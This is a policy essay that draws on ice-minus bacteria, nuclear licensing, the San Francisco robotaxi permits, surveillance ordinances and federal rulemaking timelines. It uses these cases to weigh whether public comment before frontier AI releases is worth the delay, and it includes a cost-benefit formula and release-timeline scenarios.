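### The ice-minus bacterium

Frost damages crops partly because a common bacterium, *Pseudomonas syringae*, makes a protein on which ice crystals form. In 1982 Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that he could remove the gene for that protein. If the altered "ice-minus" bacteria crowded out the ordinary ones, potato plants might survive colder nights. Lindow wanted to test this outdoors, where the bacteria could reproduce and nobody could be sure of removing them all.

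NIH approved the test. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who headed the Foundation on Economic Trends, went to court to stop it. Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984) summarises the judge's ruling that NIH had changed its rules to allow such releases and approved this one without the necessary environmental review. The judge halted the test. In February 1985 an appeals court agreed that NIH hadn't adequately considered whether it needed an impact statement, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985).

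NIH's committee met in public, and NIH had told people about the experiment. The problem was that NIH hadn't properly studied how the experiment might affect the environment. An AI developer could make the same mistake by announcing a model well in advance but inviting comments on a thin safety report.

The EPA then took over much of the decision. In November 1985 the EPA (1985) approved small field tests by Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland that had licensed Lindow's technology under the name Frostban. Rifkin's foundation challenged that permit too, and in March 1986 a judge upheld the permit. But the company had already tested Frostban on trees on the roof of its headquarters without permission. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) reports that the EPA fined the company $13,000. The agency had to reconsider the field test, and was about to approve it again in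 February 1987.

In May 1986, the EPA issued a permit for Lindow's own test at a site near Tulelake, close to the Oregon border. The university postponed it while trying to reassure residents and potato farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed*. Some of them sued anyway. The following April, a state judge refused to stop the company's test, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*.

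On 24 April 1987 the company sprayed Frostban on strawberry plants near Brentwood, California, in the first authorised outdoor release of an engineered microbe. Five days later Lindow's team planted its potatoes. The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist* describes this as the end of a five-year journey. Almost three of those years came after the first court order, though later permit disputes and the university's own postponement accounted for some of that time.

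Staff wore protective suits, and towers monitored the air. The Los Angeles Times' *Potatoes Planted in 2nd Test of Altered Bacteria* reports a 50-foot buffer around the one-acre potato plot. Vandals still attacked the plots. The company ran another test in December without incident. Early results encouraged the scientists, but Lindow complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* that monitoring had taken time from other research.

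The lawsuit improved the reasoning behind the decision, because NIH had approved an outdoor release without doing the analysis. The evidence that the delay made the test safer is much weaker. None of these accounts describes a flaw in the bacterium that an objector found and Lindow then fixed. The monitoring was useful, but regulators could have required it in 1984. The years of review didn't win general acceptance either, as the vandalism showed, though the company's rooftop experiment probably increased opposition.

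Ice-minus is a fairly close precedent for an open-weight model, because the people responsible may be unable to undo either release. But Lindow could begin with one acre, while a developer can't confine published weights to a small trial. The nearest equivalent is a preview on the developer's own servers, during which outsiders test the model and comment on whether to publish its weights. The preview would miss some of the danger, since people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. The two cases also differ in that Lindow had little reason to worry that someone would steal ice-minus and use it as a weapon.

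### Nuclear plants after Calvert Cliffs

In the 1970s an American nuclear plant needed a construction permit and an operating licence, and local people could contest both at public hearings. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had told its hearing boards that they needn't consider most environmental harms unless someone raised them. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the commission had to weigh those harms itself, even if nobody raised them.

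The court was right not to make the review depend on who turned up at the hearing. People harmed by a plant's hot waste water might never have known about it, and many people whom an AI system could harm might not know about a comment period either. The commission rewrote its procedures, and licensing slowed while its staff caught up with the extra studies. The Calvert Cliffs plant still got its licence, and its first reactor entered service in 1975.

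A dispute about emergency cooling is better evidence that hearings could affect safety. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor needs a backup system to flood the core with water before the fuel overheats. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, raised doubts about these systems in hearings on individual plants. The commission then held one national hearing, from January 1972 into 1973, on the standard for all plants.

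Under cross-examination, some of the government's own experts admitted that they doubted the calculations behind the standard. The commission then tightened it, lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, though critics wanted it tightened further. The new limit applied to every reactor of that type. Outsiders had exposed a disagreement among the experts that the commission might otherwise have kept private. To do so, they needed technical knowledge and the right to question witnesses, and an ordinary comment period provides neither.

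It is harder to show that the hearings on individual plants made them safer, beyond revealing the cooling problem. The hearings took a lot of time, but the cost of nuclear power also rose for other reasons. Regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, interest rates rose, and utilities postponed projects when demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. A hearing on an operating licence could also overlap with construction, so a two-year hearing didn't necessarily delay a plant by two years.

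## AI systems that already went through public input

Few AI systems have gone through anything like notice and comment before deployment. Robotaxis in California are the fullest example. The state regulator published each company's request, took comments, wrote a draft decision, took comments on the draft and replied to them. Some cities also hold public reviews of surveillance technology, and a few governments have told their own agencies to publish assessments of algorithms or consult people about them.

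### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers for money. In late 2020 the CPUC set the requirements for charging for driverless rides, chiefly a DMV permit and a plan for protecting passengers. It didn't set a standard for how well the cars had to perform.

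In December 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. It could already charge for them in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, asked the same month for its first permit to charge for driverless rides. Anyone could object within 20 days, and the CPUC extended the deadline for objecting to Cruise's request to 1 February when the city asked for more time.

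The city's transport agencies and its disability office objected to Cruise's request. People had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in the last seven months of 2022, and most of the cars were Cruise's. Some had blocked buses and trams, and one had run over a fire hose. The city wanted the CPUC to keep paid service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, limit the growth of the fleet, and publish data on the cars' readiness at least 30 days before any expansion.

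CPUC staff decided that the letter wasn't a valid protest, according to *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Under the commission's rules, a protest can't rest purely on policy objections or reopen an earlier decision, and the 2020 decision had not called for limits like these. Staff instead treated the letter as an ordinary comment and discussed its arguments at some length.

In May 2023 the CPUC published a draft approval and took comments for another 20 days. Of the 30 it received on Cruise, 27 supported the company, including one from Cruise itself. Disability groups disagreed with each other, so an official could not have followed all of them. The American Council of the Blind, whose members could travel alone in a driverless car, was among the supporters, while other groups told the commission they were worried about wheelchair access and whether the cars would recognise disabled pedestrians.

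The city also submitted an analysis suggesting that Cruise's cars had injury crashes much more often than human drivers. The CPUC was right to reject it, because the city had extrapolated from about 790,000 miles, and in three of the four crashes it relied on, another vehicle had struck the Cruise car from behind. In August 2023, the city conceded in comments to federal regulators that it was too early to compare crash rates (City and County of San Francisco, 2023).

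The CPUC was less convincing about the blocked streets. It agreed that the incidents were dangerous but wrote that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change its draft. Nobody had better facts, because the CPUC didn't require companies to report such incidents or even keep track of them. The city had to rely on whatever residents and its own employees reported. The commission had begun work on new reporting rules in May but didn't wait for them.

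On 7 August, three days before the vote, commissioners held a hearing on emergency services. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her staff had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars getting in their way. Cars had blocked fire stations and driven into emergency scenes, and firefighters had to deal with the cars when they had "ladders to throw". By then the city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in about a year (City and County of San Francisco, *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144*, 2023). Cruise and Waymo also disclosed at the hearing how many cars they had on the road, as the city had repeatedly asked them to do, and Waymo said it took ten minutes on average to retrieve a stranded car.

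The commission approved both requests by 3 votes to 1 on 10 August. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against them, wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would keep out of emergency scenes (Mission Local, 2023). John Reynolds, a former top lawyer at Cruise, voted in favour. He said that safety was the DMV's concern and that changing the 2020 rules would take a lengthy rulemaking (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

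### The October crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed officials a video that ended at the first stop. Nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons: the cars weren't safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

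Cruise later admitted giving federal safety regulators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It also paid a federal civil penalty of $1.5 million. It settled with the CPUC for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

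### Could the comments have prevented it?

The commenters predicted much of what happened after the vote, but not this crash. They had warned that driverless cars reacted badly to unusual situations and that more cars would mean more incidents. Nobody appears to have warned that a car might fail to detect a person underneath it. The city complained mainly about cars that stopped in traffic, but the Cruise car did its worst damage while trying to get out of the way. A regulator that acted only on that complaint might have encouraged this behaviour.

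Refusing Cruise's request wouldn't necessarily have kept the car off the street either. The company could already give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). The limits the city wanted on paid service might have meant fewer cars downtown, where the crash happened, but Cruise would still have had the right to drive there.

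The CPUC could have done more with the comments, but it chose to judge the requests only by the 2020 rules. Its staff, who can approve routine requests on their own, had sent Cruise's to the full commission because it raised policy concerns. The commission also had the power to modify or suspend permits. Shiroma's three-month delay would have lasted beyond the crash and might have given the city and the companies time to agree on how firefighters could move a stranded car.

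San Francisco sued over Waymo's permit and lost in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that a court will overturn such a decision only if no reasonable person could have reached it. The judges thought the CPUC could reasonably leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. They also noted that nobody had challenged the 2020 decision at the time. But the city didn't have the 911 calls or the firefighters' reports in 2020, and by the time it did, the commission considered the policy settled.

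San Francisco also asked for an environmental review under California law, and the CPUC refused that too. The commission had earlier called the environmental effects of the first deployments "far too speculative" to study, and it now said it needed data from the expansion to find out whether a review was necessary. An AI developer could make the same argument about almost any new model. The argument has some merit, but accepting it means the public gets the study only after the deployment.

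### What has changed since

The CPUC adopted new reporting rules in November 2024, more than a year after the vote. San Francisco had also complained that it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against driverless cars. In April 2026 the DMV approved rules that let police cite a robotaxi company for its cars' traffic violations (Zhou 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). That power came from a 2024 state law, so on this point the legislature did more for the city than the permit proceeding had.

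Waymo has kept growing. The court that upheld its permit found the company had a good safety record, although the city had raised many of the same concerns about Waymo as about Cruise. In March 2024 the CPUC approved an expansion to Los Angeles despite five protests, with 81 responses in support. By March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (2026).

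That January, Waymo had asked to expand across much of California. San Diego's transit agency protested that the cars might block its trolleys in an emergency, as they had blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco the previous month. The agency also thought local governments should have a say, and its taxi committee objected that drivers would lose their jobs. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) again dismissed these objections as outside the permitted grounds, and staff approved the expansion in August.

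However, in May the staff had asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions, which was close to the transit agency's first concern. Waymo described its incident teams and how it would communicate with riders. The protest may have prompted the question, though the power failure was public knowledge and a CPUC judge had already asked Waymo about it. Commenters can apparently influence a regulator's questions even when the regulator rules their objection out of order.

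The CPUC's rulemaking on robotaxis gives cities and unions a better chance to argue about policy. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would require companies in more of its programmes to disclose where, when and in what conditions their cars operate. Cities wanted this, and Tesla opposed it as a threat to trade secrets. But the proposal would also let staff restore a suspended company's permit, as Waymo had asked. Several cities and unions wanted the commissioners to make that decision, and the unions also wanted public input.

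### City surveillance ordinances

In some cities, residents have more power over surveillance technology because elected councils must approve it. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed ordinances requiring this approval by 2021, including Cambridge, whose ordinance Green recommends as a model.

Oakland has one of the strongest public review processes for surveillance tools. In 2016, after residents fought a plan for a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. A city department that wants a surveillance tool must take its proposal to the commission first. The city council must consider the commission's advice and may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected. The department must also report every year on how it uses the tool.

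*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, which is otherwise critical of public participation in AI, treats Oakland as a partial success. It credits four features: the council could reject the tool, the reviewers were independent of the police, the police had to justify the tool, and oversight continued after approval. But the review commission was made up of volunteers and had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents it had requested.

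Seattle's 2017 ordinance requires a department to write an impact report, take public comments and hold at least one meeting before the council votes on a technology. An advisory group adds its own assessment of the effects on civil liberties. The city also had to review more than two dozen technologies that departments already had, and it kept using them during the reviews. In 2024 the council approved police cameras and software for a real-time crime centre, although most of the advisory group wouldn't support the camera trial.

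San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that thousands of "smart" streetlights contained cameras that police were using. The city's new Privacy Advisory Board recommended against a later plan for streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it in 2023. The ordinance also required the city to review hundreds of existing technologies within a year, some of them probably harmless office tools. That deadline proved unrealistic, so the council gave departments more time, and in 2024 it narrowed the ordinance so that fewer technologies needed review. A law on AI deployments could have the same problem if it covered every minor system from the start.

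Detroit shows how much harder it is to object after the purchase. Its police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a council vote. A coalition of residents spoke against the technology at several hearings, and Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that other cities were banning it as racially biased. The council still extended the contract in September 2020. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before police acquire new surveillance technology, but police can bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

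### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County's call screeners began using the tool in August 2016. Its scores are based on data the county already holds about each family. To prepare, the county held an open competition for the work and commissioned an outside ethical review, and it later paid for independent evaluations of the process and the results. In its FAQ, the county reports six community meetings on the project, three of them at an early stage.

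*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* compares that account with what the documents record. The process evaluation names service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as outside participants. Parents the tool might score don't appear as participants in any of the documents. When asked about data at the meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only information the county already had.

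Parents in separate research published in 2019 had a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger to children. Poor families use more public services, so the county has more data about them. The official documents don't record the county considering and rejecting this objection. The ethical reviewers asked mainly whether the tool predicted accurately, and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate one. Their focus on accuracy doesn't address the parents' objection to what the tool counts as risk.

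The documents can't show that no parent spoke at a meeting, and advocacy groups may have raised the objection on parents' behalf. The paper's broader theory, that agencies record only the kinds of input that don't constrain them, is also hard to test because it counts even Oakland's failures as evidence. But the narrower finding about Allegheny is persuasive, because the county had many opportunities to publish a good answer to the objection about poverty if it had one.

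A comment period might also have drawn comments from the call screeners, who knew things the designers didn't. A 2022 study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. Screeners reduced this to 9% by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations. This is an exception to Green's finding that people usually can't correct an algorithm, though it doesn't show that the screeners were right in each case.

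### Government-wide rules in Canada and the United States

Since 2020, Canada has required algorithmic impact assessments for many automated systems that help federal departments make decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and its possible effects, and their answers determine its level, from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and, as Green notes, a final decision made by a human. The department must publish the assessment before using the system.

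The public can read the assessment, but there is no formal comment period. Compliance is also difficult to judge. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a list of 303 automated tools in the Canadian federal government. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time. Many of the tools didn't need one because they were experiments, predated the rule or didn't make decisions about people, but outsiders couldn't easily tell which departments were exempt and which had ignored the rule.

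In March 2024, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights, and to use what they learned when making decisions about it. They could consult through a public request for comments, a hearing, user testing or talks with unions. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, stop using the system, or obtain an extension or waiver.

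The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. Agencies must still seek feedback on "high-impact" AI, but only where appropriate. The new wording lists end users and the public but leaves out affected communities. This could matter a good deal, because the end user of a fraud filter is the official who runs it, not the claimant it rejects. An agency could still ask claimants as members of the public. Neither memorandum required agencies to open a docket or reply to comments.

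### Timing, refusal and reply

| Case | When could people comment? | Who could refuse? | Did anyone have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2023 | After the cars were on the road, before paid service expanded | The CPUC, which judged the requests by its 2020 rules | Yes, the CPUC replied in writing |
| Oakland, Seattle and San Diego | Before new purchases, but after the fact for existing technology | The city council | Councils had to consider the reviews and vote in public |
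| Detroit facial recognition | After the police had signed the contract | The city council, at renewal | No |
| Allegheny screening tool | At county meetings, some of them early in the project | The county | No |
| Canadian assessments | No comment period; publication comes before use | The department, or ministers for the highest-risk systems | No |
| US federal guidance | During design, development or use | The agency | No, though agencies were supposed to use the feedback |

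Commenting before a purchase is better for people who object to having a system at all. Detroit's police had already used facial recognition for three years when councillors were deciding whether to take it away. But early commenters have less evidence. San Francisco's firefighters could describe the robotaxis' faults in 2023 only because the cars were already driving there. A limited preview of a frontier model could give people some evidence while still letting them comment before its full release.

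The power to refuse made less difference than advocates might expect. Councils in San Diego and Seattle could reject the cameras, and advisers urged them to, but both councils approved them. Those decisions may have been reasonable, since councillors answer to voters who also care about crime. In Allegheny, no one outside the county could refuse the tool, and the parents' objection never reached a vote.

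The CPUC gave the fullest written answers of any authority in this section, but it still approved Cruise's expansion without the limits the city wanted. It could answer nearly every objection by saying that its 2020 rules didn't require more. An AI regulator that took comments only on general standards could end up answering objections the same way if it had no power to act on dangers the standards didn't mention.

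## What delay costs

California's decision on Cruise's robotaxis took about eight months, but the comment period on the draft lasted 20 days. Under federal procedures, too, people comment for weeks, while officials spend months or years studying the subject, answering the comments and defending the decision in court. An AI law could include the comment period without the rest, so how long it delays deployment depends mostly on how much of the procedure it copies.

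### How long rules take

Under a 1993 executive order, agencies are supposed to allow at least 60 days for comment in most cases, but they don't always do so. NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, points out that the federal housing department gave only 30 days for each of two recent proposals.

Even a 60-day comment period is a small part of the time it takes to make a rule. Yackee and Yackee found that the median time from proposed rule to final rule was 12 months and the mean was 18, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013). Officials spend much of the remaining time reading comments, revising the rule and getting it approved. In GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, Department of Transportation officials estimated that this work took them about a year and a half after comments closed.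 The Securities and Exchange Commission finished some rules within six months of proposing them.

Agencies also work on a rule before they propose it. GAO traced 16 rules from the start of that work and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. For most of them, preparing the proposal took at least as long as finalizing it. GAO warns that its sample isn't representative, but the pattern makes sense because agencies do most of their research before publishing a proposal.

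Advocates disagree about whether notice-and-comment rulemaking is slow. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found that the median rule took 401 days from its first appearance on the government's public agenda to final publication. About 46% took less than a year, and 11% took more than five years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* emphasises the slow rules. It found that rules with large economic effects took 4.4 years on average if the agency had asked for comments before writing a proposal, twice as long as those without this extra step. The choice of figures may reflect the fact that Cato wants fewer rules and Public Citizen wants more.

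Agencies probably save the extra round for difficult rules, so it may not have caused all of that delay. Agencies also work faster when the White House wants rules quickly, which is why they completed 61 major rules, by Cato's count, within about two years of the 2010 financial and health care laws. An agency writing AI standards could probably move fast if the president cared about them.

### Impact statements and lawsuits

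Environmental impact statements take longer to complete than most rules, although completion times have fallen. The latest official figures are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

| Period measured | 2010–18 | 2021–24 | 2024 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to final statement, median | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
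| Notice of intent to decision, median | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | Not given |
| Notice of intent to decision, mean | 4.5 years | 3.8 years | Not given |

The means are higher because a few statements take more than a decade. The Council also counted time when nobody was working on a statement, for instance because the applicant had changed the project or run short of money. The figures therefore measure how long people waited, not how much work the law required.

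In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to finish a full statement and one year to finish an assessment, and required them to report any deadlines they missed. Agencies finished 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, compared with 24% in 2019. The Council said it was too early to credit the deadlines, since agencies had begun many of those statements before Congress acted. More recently, E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* reports that the Trump administration has cut the time the Interior Department takes.

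*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that agencies had used categorical exclusions, which take only days or weeks, for 91% of energy-related actions. Agencies also finished full environmental impact statements faster when they could build on an earlier study of a whole programme, though this comparison leaves out the time spent on the earlier study. An AI regulator could similarly study a family of models once and then review only what was new in each.

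Lawsuits can add years of delay. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 cases under the National Environmental Policy Act. The median project spent a year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. Courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its analysis in only 26% of rulings. In an earlier institute study of 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, agencies won about 80%, according to Forest Policy Pub's *The Breakthrough Institute NEPA Litigation Report* (2024).

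The institute, which wants faster building, concluded in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* that these lawsuits overwhelmingly serve to delay projects. One of its examples is a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of a California forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013, a judge stopped the work in 2017 until the Forest Service did more analysis, and an appeals court sided with the agency in 2019. The following year, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area. The judge had found a real flaw in the agency's study of a threatened owl, and nobody can say whether the thinning would have helped, but waiting can carry risks too.

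Critics on the environmental law blog Legal Planet think the institute claims too much. *Collecting useful data on NEPA* objects that appeals court decisions are a poor guide to litigation as a whole because they leave out, for example, disputes that the parties settled or didn't appeal. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) calls the larger study better, but says the study's recommendations ignore limitations acknowledged elsewhere in the study. An agency's high success rate also doesn't show that lawsuits are useless, because the prospect of being sued may have made the agency's analysis more careful.

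For a frontier model, the timing of a lawsuit might matter more than its outcome. The Breakthrough Institute found that opponents typically sued within six months of a project's approval. By then a developer might well have replaced the model. If the court let the release go ahead while the case was pending, the judgment would mainly affect later models. If the court blocked the release for a year and seven months, the developer would probably abandon the model even if it won.

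### How fast AI moves

OpenAI had recently released GPT-5.5 when it announced a version for cyber defenders on 30 April 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026). It opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners a little over eight weeks later, on 26 June. This is one interval at one company, but it gives a rough idea of how long a model stays new.

The argument over the June executive order was about periods of similar length. The draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, longer than OpenAI's interval. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that some companies wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) called this a minor win for the industry and found the rest of the order much the same as the draft.

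Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) warns that the practical delay can be longer than those 30 days, because the limited preview comes on top of them. GPT-5.6's preview had lasted 12 days when Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. The government's review may have taken longer, because OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do before the preview began.

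Those 12 days were apparently of some use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI also sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A short review can evidently lead to changes when the reviewers have access to the model and the developer's engineers.

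If an agency took the median 12 months to turn a proposed AI standard into a final rule, a developer that kept up OpenAI's pace would release about six models in the meantime, none of which would have to wait for the rule. The delay would mainly harm the people the standard was meant to protect and would hardly affect developers.

### One release under three procedures

Suppose a developer has finished its own tests and written a safety report by day 0. Government evaluators then test the model for 30 days, and selected partners use it for another 14. Without public comment, the developer would release it on day 44. The table shows what happens if the law requires a 30-day comment period after the government's testing, a 30-day comment period during that testing, or a full impact statement, assuming in each case that officials can answer the comments in 14 days.

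| Step | Comment after testing | Comment alongside testing | Full impact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Days 0–30 | Days 0–30 | During the study |
| Partner preview | Days 30–44 | Days 30–44 | During the study |
| Public comment | Days 30–60 | Days 0–30 | At the start, and on a draft if the law requires it |
| Replies to comments | Days 60–74 | Days 30–44 | During the study |
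| Release | Day 74 | Day 44 | About day 800 |
| Days added | 30 | None | About 760 |

When the comment period follows testing, people can read the government's results and the partners' early findings before they comment. This version is the most informative of the three for its length, but it adds a month of delay.

Running the comment period alongside testing does not delay release if everything goes well. Commenters would have only the developer's report, but they could still influence the testing. Officials could also publish the test results on day 30 and take comments for another week, though they would then have only a week to answer them. If a comment gave a reason for ten more days of testing, the release would slip by ten days.

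The impact statement column uses the 2024 median of 2.2 years. At OpenAI's pace, the company would have about thirteen newer models by the time it could release this one. Reviews can overlap, so it might still release a model every eight weeks, but each would be more than two years old by then. If opponents then sued and a judge halted the release for the median length of a case, the model would come out on about day 1,380, when few people would still want it.

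The 14-day reply period is probably the weakest assumption. It is very short compared with the Department of Transportation's year and a half, and a popular model could attract far more comments than most rules. If officials needed 90 days, a model whose comment period followed testing would be released on day 150 instead of day 74. A firm deadline would help only if the agency had enough staff to meet it, or if the law let officials first answer the few comments that raised serious new points.

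Cutting the comment period from 30 days to 15 would save much less time and would mostly hurt volunteers and small organisations, who need time to find and read the notice. A legislature worried about delay would do better to limit the study, the replies and the power of courts to halt a release.

### When is the delay worth it?

A comment procedure is worth its delay if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of waiting:

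**p × H > d × c**

Here *p* is the chance that public comment prevents a harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *d* is the number of days the procedure adds, and *c* is the net cost of each day.

Suppose, for illustration, that public comment has a 2% chance of preventing a $5 billion harm, and that each day of delay costs $3 million. The expected benefit of comment is $100 million. A 30-day delay costs $90 million, leaving a net benefit of $10 million. A 60-day delay costs $180 million, resulting in a net loss of $80 million. The break-even point is a little over 33 days.

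An impact statement that added 760 days would cost about $2.3 billion. To justify that delay, comment would need a 46% chance of preventing the $5 billion harm, which is hard to believe. A comment period that ran alongside testing and added no days would pay off at almost any *p*, as long as the procedure was cheap. GAO reports that the Environmental Protection Agency spent more than $13 million on panels, meetings and analyses for seven related drinking-water rules, or nearly $2 million each. That sum excludes the agency's own staff, but it is small compared with the other amounts here.

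The chance *p* is easy to overestimate because it requires that the model would otherwise cause the harm, that a commenter points out something the testers missed, and that someone then fixes it. If the chances were 10%, 40% and 50%, *p* would be 2%. But in Alexander Love's study of federal rules, agencies made a matching change in only about a third of the cases where they cited a comment. Replacing the 50% with a third lowers the expected benefit to about $67 million, which no longer covers the cost of the 30-day wait.

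The size of the harm depends on whether anyone can stop it later. For a model on the developer's own servers, *H* should include only the damage done before the developer notices and fixes the problem. For an open-weight model, it should include all the damage people might do with copies of it.

People who fear a catastrophe will put *H* far higher than $5 billion. If a model might help cause a $1 trillion epidemic, even a one-in-10,000 chance that public comment would prevent it is worth $100 million. But nobody can tell a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, which would be worth only $1 million. That disagreement can't be settled with the formula, but the formula does show that it is about *p* and not about how much people value safety.

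Each day of delay, the public loses the extra value the new model would have provided over whatever people use while they wait. A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of this loss, because many of its customers would keep paying for an older model or use a competitor's. OpenAI described Terra, a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business waiting for Terra could have done much the same work with GPT-5.5 at a higher price. The loss would be much greater for a model that could do something valuable for the first time, such as diagnosing a disease that earlier models missed.

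Delay also prevents the harm a new model would do in ordinary use, so that harm has to be subtracted from the daily cost. If the model would save businesses $4 million a day but help criminals steal $1 million a day, the net cost of waiting is $3 million a day.

### When waiting helps

A day's delay can even do more good than harm. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. If banks, hospitals and power companies get it first, they can repair some of those weaknesses before criminals can use the model to find them. An extra day may then prevent enough theft and disruption to outweigh the benefits everyone else loses by waiting.

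The government had a similar reason for staggering the release of GPT-5.6. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could get the model.

If *c* were minus $1 million, a 30-day wait would produce a gain of $30 million even if nobody sent a useful comment. But the gain would come from the preview, which could exist without any comment procedure. Taking comments during the wait would add little cost.

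This benefit doesn't last, because defenders fix the most serious and obvious problems first, and some organisations are slow to install repairs however long they have. Suppose each of the first 20 days of waiting brings a net gain of $1 million, and each day after that costs $3 million. A 30-day wait would have a net cost of $10 million, and a 60-day wait would have a net cost of $100 million. The earlier example's 2% chance of preventing a $5 billion harm is also worth $100 million, so a 60-day wait would just break even.

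The benefit also depends on who gets access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was to approve customers for the GPT-5.6 preview one by one. A large bank is more likely to be approved than a rural hospital, which attackers can go after with the tools they already have. OpenAI counted cyber defenders among those who lose when a release is delayed, and this can be true of defenders without the model even though waiting helps those who have it. The benefit disappears once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

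### Who bears the delay

The formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A programmer who waits a month for a better model may have nothing to fear from its faults, while a rental applicant who would be rejected because of those faults may never use the model directly. Someone who thinks the applicant's loss matters more could accept a delay that loses money overall.

OpenAI named users, developers, businesses and partners abroad, as well as the cyber defenders, as groups affected by a delay. Most users who lose from a delay lose only a little and may not know it. Patients could lose much more if the model improved their care. Since few of these people are likely to comment, an agency should estimate their losses instead of relying on developers, who have profits to protect.

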